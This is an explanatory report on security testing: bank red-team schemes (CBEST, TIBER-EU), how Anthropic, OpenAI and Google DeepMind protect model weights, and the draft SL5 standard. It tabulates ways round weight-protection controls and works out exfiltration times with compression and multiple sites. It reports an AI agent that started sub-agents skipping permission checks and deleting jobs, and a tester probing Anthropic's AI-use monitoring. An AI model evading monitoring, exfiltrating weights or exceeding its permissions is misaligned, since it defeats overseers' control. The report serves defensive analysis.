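DOT&E has also lost staff. In 2026 GAO found that the remaining officials were responsible for more weapons, often outside their areas of expertise, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO warned that this increased the chance of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it did not identify a case of this happening. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* said the office would combine tests and use more data from across a weapon's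 development. This could make better use of scarce testers, but it would not replace an independent attack if most of the data came from the people building the weapon.

Secrecy can prevent the Pentagon from making full use of its tests. It usually classifies information about flaws in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher, because an enemy could exploit them. But officials who studied flaws across the department told GAO that they could not share the details with other weapon programmes. Some experts said that designers were still putting known flaws into new systems because nobody had told them about the problems in earlier ones.

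## Attack tests required of banks in Britain and the European Union

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union require the most important banks to hire outside testers, who attack the banks' live systems for weeks without the security staff's knowledge. The banks must also follow ordinary security rules, so the attacks test whether their existing controls work. The Bank of England started the oldest of these schemes, CBEST, in 2014. Some people now want to copy the model for AI developers.

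### Three connected schemes

CBEST was the first scheme of its kind led by a central bank, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*. At the launch, the Bank of England's Andrew Gracie said the results should give "a direct readout on a firm's capability to withstand cyber-attacks", Private Banker International reported. The regulators now use CBEST to supervise banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run markets and payment systems. A firm takes the test when its regulator asks, when it volunteers, or after an incident, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, though a regulator's request is presumably hard to refuse.

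In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could choose to adopt. The EU then made such tests compulsory for some firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires these firms to hold a test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the frequency. The ECB updated TIBER-EU to match the law, according to its *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

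The ECB oversees the tests of the largest banks it supervises, and in November 2025 it adopted TIBER-EU for them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). Systemically important firms have until January 2028 to hold their first test under the law, according to *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, compliance notes by the German company BAUER GROUP. Many may therefore not have held one yet.

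### One test from start to finish

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt must carry out a test under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The authority writes to one contact at the bank and assigns a test manager. The bank sets up a small control team to run the test, and everyone involved refers to the bank by a code name.

The control team lists the bank's critical functions, whose failure would seriously harm its finances or services or put it in breach of its licence. Ten functions are enough for most banks. For each system that supports these functions, the team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. A flag for the payment system might be to gain the ability to change a payment instruction. The bank's management approves the list, and the test manager checks it.

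A threat intelligence company then studies the bank as an attacker would, usually for four to six weeks. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing social media posts by employees. It also describes the groups most likely to attack the bank and how they work. It uses these findings to draft a range of scenarios, and the control team chooses at least three. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information. One scenario may use methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet.

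In the scenarios for the Frankfurt bank, a state might try to halt payments by breaking into a software supplier, a criminal gang to alter payment instructions, and a disloyal employee to copy clients' files. The testers spend two or three weeks turning these scenarios into a detailed plan.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers can enter through any part of the bank's network and change their methods when something blocks them. They report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, but it should not hand them a flag or switch off a defence. If the defenders catch them, the control team looks for a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can finish a scenario together.

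After the attack, the control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers have four weeks to write up what they did, and the defenders then compare that account with their own logs. The two sides replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They also work through alternative attacks, sometimes on the live systems. All of this must happen within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

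Once the authority has checked both sides' reports, the bank has eight weeks to deliver a summary and a repair plan. The plan states who will fix each weakness, by when, and what could happen if they don't. After the authority approves both documents, it signs an attestation that the test followed the rules.

If preparation takes the full six months allowed, the attack takes 12 weeks and every other stage takes its maximum usual time, the process lasts

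26 + 6 + 3 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 65 weeks,

or about 15 months, plus the time the authority needs for its checks. A CBEST test takes nine to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

### What keeps the test from becoming a formality

Secrecy is the first safeguard. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that security staff who know a test is coming will probably be more alert than usual, so the result will be too favourable. But a bank also needs someone who knows about the test and can stop its staff from reporting the testers to the police. The control team therefore includes people at the top of the chain through which staff report serious incidents.

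None of the schemes has a pass mark. If a bank could fail, its managers would have a strong reason to leave out weak systems or hire lenient testers. But without a pass mark, a bank that loses every flag in a week can receive the same attestation as one that loses none in 12 weeks. The attestation is therefore even weaker evidence of security than a US agency's authorisation to operate, which requires an official to accept the remaining risk. The useful evidence is in the summary and the repair plan, which the public doesn't see.

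The tests have no pass mark, but a bank may still want to look good to its supervisor, and it chooses and pays its testers. CBEST therefore requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The regulator can also ask for drafts of the testers' reports, which makes it harder for a bank to get findings softened unnoticed. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test if the bank or the testers break the rules.

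The regulators also control who can do the testing. CBEST testers need accreditation from the Bank of England, and EU law requires testers to have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming, according to Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*. A bank that uses its own staff must bring in outsiders for at least every third test, and the largest banks can't use their own staff. The UK regulators strongly encourage firms to change testing companies between tests. Changing companies should help with a problem that CISA found at a federal agency, whose defenders had learned to catch their usual red team but missed a new one.

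CBEST has the clearest arrangements for repairs. After the test, the regulator tracks the repair plan for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm must confirm when it has completed each action. That is a considerable improvement on the arrangements at OPM, which faced no penalty for missing deadlines, and in the US weapon programme that had fixed one of 20 known flaws by its next test. The ECB's framework says only that the supervisor "might" follow up, but the EU rules call for test managers and supervisors to cooperate closely on the repair plan.

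A bank may be less open with testers if their findings go straight to its supervisor. EU authorities are encouraged to keep test managers out of the bank's supervision during a test, while CBEST puts supervisors and cyber specialists on the same regulatory team.

### What testers found in UK firms

Before 2023, UK regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish an anonymised summary each year. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic precautions. The next summary came out on 13 December 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024), and the latest was online by January 2026. The table compares the main weaknesses in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) and *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025).

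| Area | 2024 findings | 2025 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access | Administrator logins without a second proof of identity; passwords in plain text | Weak passwords; passwords in plain text; too few limits on administrators |
| Machines and data | Inconsistent settings; missing updates | The same, plus weak encryption of stored data |
| Networks | Too few internal barriers | The same |
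| Staff | Employees fell for phishing; passwords left in shared folders | The same, plus helpdesks that barely checked callers' identities |
| Detection | Poorly tuned software; failure to notice data leaving; failure to contain testers after discovering them | Poorly tuned software; failure to notice data leaving; poor inspection of network traffic |

Most of these are basic weaknesses, although the testers often imitated highly capable states. The 2025 findings come from 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. That figure is hard to interpret because one intrusion involves many steps and the regulators didn't publish how many tactics failed. They also didn't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness.

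Each summary covers only the firms tested in that cycle, and most firms tested in 2025 may not have been tested in 2024, so the similarity between the years doesn't necessarily mean that firms ignored their repair plans. To find out whether repairs last, the regulators would have to compare successive tests of the same firm.

The findings partly support control baselines. Australia's Essential Eight includes installing updates, limiting administrators' powers and requiring a second proof of identity, and a firm that did all three everywhere would have closed some of the testers' routes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the 2025 summary, cites Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to China, as a real example of a capable attacker using such routes. The group relied on valid accounts to stay inside networks.

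But these firms are among the most closely supervised in Britain, so they are unlikely to be ignorant of the basic rules. Banks already use public databases of known flaws to decide what to update, as American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out. They probably struggle to apply the rules to every machine and account in a very large organisation. Attack tests are good at finding the ones they miss, because testers have every reason to look for them.

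The tests also found weaknesses that the Essential Eight would not fix, such as missing barriers inside networks and poor detection. Knowing about attackers was not enough either. In 2025 the firms rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area, but testers found passwords in spreadsheets.

### Cost, scarce testers and live systems

BAUER GROUP puts the typical budget for an EU test at €150,000 to €500,000. The figure is rough, comes from a company that doesn't have to run these tests itself, and may not include the time of the bank's own staff. Spread over three years, even the higher amount is about €167,000 a year, which a large bank can easily afford. A small firm might get more from spending the money on basic controls. The EU rules limit the tests to firms for which the tests' complexity and risk are justified. In 2024, the UK regulators introduced a related scheme,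 STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms.

Banks may find it harder to find qualified testers than to pay for them. External testers need at least five references from earlier assignments, and the manager of the threat intelligence team needs at least five years' experience, according to Springlex (2025). These rules keep beginners away from live payment systems, but they also make it hard for new companies to enter the market. The European Commission evidently expected some shortages, because a bank that can't find fully qualified providers may use others if it manages the extra risk. Many banks could also seek testers at the same time as the 2028 deadline approaches.

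Testers working on live systems could crash them, damage data or reveal it to the wrong people, and a failure at a large bank could affect other banks. Testing a copy of the network would be safer, but the copy might lack the old passwords and forgotten servers that testers exploit on the real one. The schemes accept some risk and try to limit it. Banks check their backups before the test, and the control team can halt the attack at any time. In a CBEST test, the testers can stop once they are in a position to do damage, but the test then doesn't show how well the bank would recover.

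### Whether the tests reduce breaches

There is little public evidence that tested banks suffer fewer breaches, and such evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose an untested bank has a 4% chance of a serious breach each year, and testing halves that risk. Researchers who compared 100 untested banks with 100 tested ones for a year would expect four breaches in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups would also differ from the start, because regulators choose the most important banks to test, and attackers probably target those banks more.

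Repeated tests would provide quicker evidence. Every TIBER-EU summary records which flags the testers captured, which leg-ups they needed and what the defenders detected. A bank that lost three flags in its first test and one in its second, with fewer leg-ups, has probably improved, although the second team may have been weaker or its scenarios harder. Authorities could publish these results for groups of banks without naming any. Until then, the best argument for the tests is that they find serious weaknesses and lead to repair plans. The tests therefore probably reduce breaches, but this doesn't show by how much.

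### How far the tests fall short of a state

A €500,000 test costs less than the $1 million that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate's operation, and about a twentieth of the $10 million it assumes for a standard operation by a leading state. TIBER-EU contracts also forbid testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. CBEST tests may leave out physical attacks, while TIBER-EU lets testers try to enter a building if the bank agrees and they stay within the law.

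Leg-ups partly make up for these limits. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of getting into a bank's internal network, while testers have a 30% chance in 12 weeks. Once inside, either has a 50% chance of reaching the payment system. Without help, the testers would reach the payment system in 15% of tests, although the state would reach it 45% of the time. If the control team gives the testers an internal account, they can test the second step directly, and the bank learns that anyone who gets in has a 50% chance of reaching the payment system.

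The leg-up works less well if the state is also better at the second step. An internal account doesn't give the testers a zero-day for a system deep inside the network, or a chance to rehearse against the bank's monitoring software. Even if the testers captured no flags after a generous leg-up, the bank should not assume it could withstand a top-priority state operation.

The tests also reflect financial regulators' concerns, which are mainly about disruption. CBEST concentrates on services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system, and the attackers that testers imitated most often in 2025 wanted to disrupt the firm or make money. TIBER-EU requires at least one scenario that threatens secrecy, but covert theft by spies is only one of several concerns. An organisation with one very valuable secret would need different flags. For example, it could ask testers to copy a dummy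 file of the same size out of its network, and count the defence as successful only if defenders stopped the copy before it left.

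## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind protect model weights

Bank supervisors see the results of banks' attack tests, but outsiders know much less about the security of AI developers, and most of what they know comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detail. It says that its protections are not meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and that no other leading developer can stop them either.

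### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic describes its security in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An appendix on model weights lists ten controls. The table's first column follows the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The other two columns are inferences from how such controls usually work.

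| Control | How it could hinder a thief | What might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Slows the copying of the weights | Carrying out a drive |
| Two people must approve access to the weights | One bribed employee is not enough | Two stolen accounts, or a flaw in the approval software |
| Only approved programs can run | Blocks the thief's own tools | Tampering with an approved program, as at SolarWinds |
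| Hardware security keys | A stolen password alone fails | Taking over a computer after its user has logged in |
| Device authorisation | A login from an unknown laptop fails | Taking over an authorised laptop |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Makes it harder to copy the weights to outside storage | Sending the data out another way |
| Hourly login checks for privileged cloud accounts | A stolen session soon expires | Stealing a new session, or working fast |
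| Network segmentation | Adds steps to the attack | A zero-day in the gateway |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Gives defenders a chance to notice | Rehearsing against the same software |
| Privileged operations only from approved network locations | A stolen administrator account fails from outside | Working from an approved location |

Anthropic's controls overlap with Australia's Essential Eight, which also covers approved programs, stronger logins and limits on administrators. But two-person approval and bandwidth limits are meant to stop someone from copying a large secret file, so Anthropic seems to have chosen its controls with theft in mind.

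Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and removed them from the public version, without saying which six. This is reasonable, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker. It also means that readers can't tell how far to rely on any one control. If the six were a random selection, the chance that two-person approval and the bandwidth limit were both free of caveats would be

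4/10 × 3/9 ≈ 13%.

An exception to a control can matter more than the control. CISA's red team, for example, got past a federal agency's identity management system by finding accounts the agency had never enrolled in it. Some of the caveats may still be trivial.

Anthropic disclosed an incident in which an employee whose AI use was exempt from logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring of AI use did not cover those either. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

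A thief who only copied files would not have deleted anything, though other defences, such as network traffic monitoring, might still have caught a large transfer. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring of AI use still does not cover every employee or all activity on its most sensitive clusters.

### Which attackers are out of scope

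Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. They are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. Anthropic considers sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days (previously unknown software flaws), out of scope. In such a chain, one flaw might let the attacker into a browser, a second might give control of the computer, and a third might get past the barrier around the weights.

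Security controls can still stop some attacks by groups that are out of scope. Salt Typhoon's hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and Anthropic's ten controls would probably stop some state operations that rely on such flaws. But a state would probably be willing to use its zero-days to steal a leading AI model.

The exclusion of insiders may be just as important. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with modest resources. Anthropic's protections fall short of SL3 by its own description if its term "sophisticated insiders" includes people like this, but they could still meet SL3 if the term covers only employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

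Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computers at several cloud providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. It also expects AI models to improve faster than defences, which would make attackers more capable. Finally, a rival can try to imitate a model by training another one on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic is making this harder and checking its customers more closely, which makes stealing the weights relatively more worthwhile.

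### How long it would take to copy the weights

A limit on outgoing data is useful because model weights are very large files. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy them out in

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. If the developer restricts outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, the same copy takes about 18.5 days. The first theft could be over before the morning shift arrives, while the second would have to continue through more than two working weeks.

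This calculation assumes that the thief has to move all 2 terabytes, but a thief with enough access could shrink the model before copying it. Developers often shrink models by storing each number less precisely. A model shrunk to a quarter of its size might work slightly less well, but it would probably still be very useful to a foreign government.

It also assumes that all the data leaves through one restricted connection. If the developer keeps copies of the weights at four sites, each with its own limit, a thief with access to all four could take a different quarter from each.

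| Method | Data to move | Combined speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tight limit | 2 terabytes | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| Limit works as planned | 2 terabytes | 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| Thief shrinks the weights first | 0.5 terabytes | 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days |
| Thief shrinks them and uses four sites | 0.5 terabytes | 40 megabits per second | 28 hours |

The limit also has to be high enough for the model to send answers to the developer's customers. A busy service might produce a million words or word fragments a second. At about four bytes each, that is 32 megabits per second, more than three times the limit in the example. The developer could set a strict limit on the machines that store the weights and a looser one on those that send out answers. But the machines that produce the answers also need the weights, so a barrier between them and the outside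 world has to let text through and stop weights. An attacker with a zero-day for that barrier could turn off the limit.

Finally, the bandwidth limit depends on defenders monitoring for theft. If they have an independent 3% chance of noticing the thief each day, they have a 43% chance of noticing within 18.5 days but only a 13% chance within 4.6 days. An employee who can copy the weights onto a drive avoids the limit, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The limit therefore also depends on two-person approval and physical security, among other controls, and testers should try to defeat them together.

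### Why Anthropic will not commit to SL4 alone

Anthropic sets out its plans in version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do as models become more capable. The table covers the parts relevant to theft.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
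|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | "Moonshot" security research; logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4; controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

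Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the last of these thresholds, because they could not yet replace all its researchers.

Even Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 may be too weak for its purpose. At the last threshold, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make even people backed by the strongest states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 does not cover those states' top-priority operations, which a model that could automate AI research would presumably attract. Anthropic names SL4 but says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers, so it could be stricter than SL4.

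In earlier, stricter versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now says it can't unilaterally commit to the industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

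Improving one company's security achieves fairly little if a state can steal an equally capable model from another. For example, if three developers have equally capable models and each has an independent 50% chance of losing its weights to a state this year, the state has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one model. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 77.5%. If all three do so, it falls to about 27%.

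That changes if one developer is clearly ahead. A state that wanted the most capable model could then steal it from only one company, and cutting that company's risk from 50% to 10% would cut the state's chances by the same amount. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. If Anthropic has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations, and to delay its work if necessary. But Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and it may be hard to know how far behind its competitors are.

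The argument also applies better to a pause than to security, because a developer that pauses gives up progress to its rivals, while one that protects its weights keeps rivals from getting them cheaply. There is still a conflict, since strong security slows researchers down and costs money. In late November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks on its own, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The new protections seem aimed more at AI models that hack without permission than at people trying to steal the models.

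Instead of committing to SL4, Anthropic promises to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects, which it describes as ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, it announced that it had launched the planned projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals (Anthropic, 2026). Launching a project is easy to confirm but does not yet protect anything, much like the federal zero trust tasks that agencies could finish by submitting a plan.

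In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi was unimpressed by the plans for automated research as a whole: "That won't be enough, even if you fully get all of it." This was partly because good security would prevent theft but not the other dangers of such research. Thezvi also thought the theft of Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, would be extremely bad, and objected that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. However, thezvi had approved of the policy's reference to SL4, and praised Anthropic for disclosing so many of its own failures.

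About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an external review of whether it has followed the policy. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even if a state could steal its weights. A separate external review of the risk report would assess whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk is sound. That review is compulsory only when Anthropic has both passed the threshold for automated research and removed important information from the public version of the report. A trust that helps oversee the company can request one at other times.

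### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie their security to what their models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a "High" standard of security for models that could, for example, help novices make known biological weapons. Its examples of suitable controls include regular checks by outside auditors. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for the more dangerous "Critical" capabilities, and said it would halt development of a model that reached them until it had one. But it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

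Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels. The February 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 security for models that could greatly help people make biological weapons, and roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic later chose the same level for automated research. Google DeepMind also said that its measures would be much less valuable if other developers did not adopt them, which left it, like Anthropic and OpenAI, some room to do less if its competitors did less.

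All three companies also have ordinary security certificates, such as ISO 27001 certification, for services they sell. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the company assesses its risks and applies suitable controls in the part of the business the certificate covers. The certificate helps customers decide whether to upload confidential files, but the standard does not require a company to show that it could protect its model weights from a nation-state attacker.

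The clearest public test of OpenAI's defences came in September 2026, when three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, Rao reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Companies run them so that outsiders will report flaws before a real attacker uses them.

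RAND assumes a hundred people for a standard state operation, so the success of these three is a bad sign. But the security levels concern the theft of weights, and an intruder inside a company may still be several steps from its models. Bug hunters usually report a flaw once they have demonstrated it, without trying the remaining steps.

Anthropic has also let an outsider attack part of its defences. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for ways round Anthropic's monitoring of AI use. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. All were less serious than weaknesses the company already knew about.

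### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and had access for about two weeks.

Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody accessed the weights or exposed customer data. Anthropic could cancel the key, but it could not have revoked a copy of the weights. After reviewing the logs, it judged the risk to be low. The commentator thezvi was more worried that the contractors might have collected the model's answers to train another model.

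The failure happened at a supplier, as it did when a hacker logged in to OPM's network with a KeyPoint employee's password. Anthropic's ten controls protect the weights, and they may all have worked while people outside the company used a model they should not have had. The incident also suggests that detection was a bigger problem than response. The response took ninety minutes, less than 0.5% of the two weeks the contractors had access, so an instant response would barely have shortened their access.

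A second failure involving the same kind of supplier lasted much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons blocked nothing in the traffic from people hired by outside companies to rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so reviewing that record would not have revealed the problem. The filters are meant to prevent misuse, not theft of model weights, and Anthropic's later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. But the failure shows that a developer can wrongly believe for 11 months that an important control is working.

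### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

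Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on security did not match what they said about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

The rating fits Thiergart's estimate from May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both estimates are right, the companies have gained about one level in 19 months. The next level is likely to take longer, because SL4 requires them to stop attacks with ten times the people and budget.

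Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had described the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection, since an outsider can scan a company's public servers and interview former employees but can't confirm that two people have to approve access to the weights. Reviewers without access may miss good controls, but they may also miss weaknesses, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or an account that skips the usual checks.

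The objection matters less for the main finding, because Anthropic says its protections do not cover the most sophisticated state attacks. The dispute is mostly about whether the companies can reliably stop criminals and ordinary insiders. Anthropic could help settle that by commissioning the outside attack test in RAND's SL3 benchmark and publishing how far the testers got.

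## The SL5 standard: a control list written for the strongest attackers

If the December 2026 assessments are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are about two levels short of SL5, the level at which a system might stop a strong state's top-priority operation. In March 2026, a group of security specialists published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft list of controls for reaching SL5. It appears to be the first public control baseline written for an attacker with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

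### Who wrote it and for whom

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people did the technical work, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse its contents. Their names are therefore not evidence that either company will adopt it.

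Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a developer's models to be worth more doing research inside the company than answering customers' questions. This helps explain their most drastic requirement, that the network holding the models have no connection to any outside network. A developer that followed it could not offer those models to the public over the internet.

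The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Putting up a shielded building or designing a new chip takes longer than six months, so version 0.1 covers only work that has to start years ahead. It has 43 controls, grouped into ten families such as access control and personnel security. Ten of the controls mostly refer the reader to an existing federal guide on suppliers. The complete list would be much longer.

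The controls support five streams of work:

| Stream | Main requirements | Attacks they address |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; "weight enclaves", isolated inner networks that hold the weights | Remote break-ins and copying |
| Physical | Shielded rooms, double-door entrances, no wireless devices | Intruders, hidden devices, reading signals from equipment |
| Machine | AI chips that run only approved code and keep their data from the host computer | Control of the host computer, tampering with the chip |
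| Personnel | Five levels of vetting and monitoring | Recruited or planted employees |
| Supply chain | Inspection of hardware, screening of outside data | Altered parts, poisoned training data |

### Why it builds on a federal catalogue

The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes to SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US agencies use under FISMA. Each entry reproduces the catalogue's text, then fills in blanks or adds guidance. For example, one control requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for certain components, with a blank for the organisation to list them. The overlay fills in the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings.

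Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organisations already know the catalogue, those that use it can easily adopt the additions, and an overlay shows only what is new. However, the overlay leaves some values unset. For example, the catalogue's control against data theft requires regular attempts to get data out but lets the organisation choose how often. The overlay does not set a frequency either, so a company could apparently comply by making one attempt every five years.

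The full version will build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online draft, IL6 combines the strictest ordinary federal cloud requirements with rules for national security systems and classified information. The catalogue also offers optional overlays, which are sets of extra controls for particular threats, such as an AI model acting as a disloyal insider or an untrustworthy construction firm. These would let a developer choose controls based on the attackers it expects, although two of the four overlays are still placeholders.

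RAND wanted SL5 systems to be protected as well as top secret intelligence material, which has a higher classification than Secret. The overlay gets closer to this by borrowing from ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, shielding must keep radio signals in, and guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material has been left out. The overlay is stricter than the usual rules in one respect, because it requires protected cabling even for encrypted traffic from a weight enclave.

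NIST is writing its own AI overlays in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It plans five, for generative models, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST removed "AI" from the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. Most of the overlays are for organisations that use AI, such as a hospital with a diagnostic model, and NIST does not design them around a billion-dollar attacker. The developer overlay might eventually overlap with the SL5 standard, but the only outline NIST had released by January 2026 was for predictive models.

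### Four controls and the attacks they answer

The overlay requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, even if a state has got in and starts copying the model. An attacker with a zero-day might switch off a software limit, but would probably have to tamper with the equipment to remove a hardware one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit is attractive because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its connections, however they got in.

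The overlay does not say how low the limit should be. RAND proposed that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave a completely isolated network by any means. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months to copy. But a thief could take only part of the model or compress it first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes, so RAND advised developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. A 200-gigabyte copy would take four months, and better compression could make a safe limit too loose within a year.

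A state might instead tap the cable between two of the developer's buildings. If it knew of a flaw in the device that encrypts the traffic, or had compromised the manufacturer, it could read everything. The overlay therefore requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that the attacker has to defeat each one. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether this is enough over long distances. They prohibit direct connections between weight enclaves.

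To guard against bribery, the overlay requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, as Anthropic already does for access to them. At least one of the two must have passed the highest level of vetting. A developer can enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. The control fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if the attacker has recruited both people.

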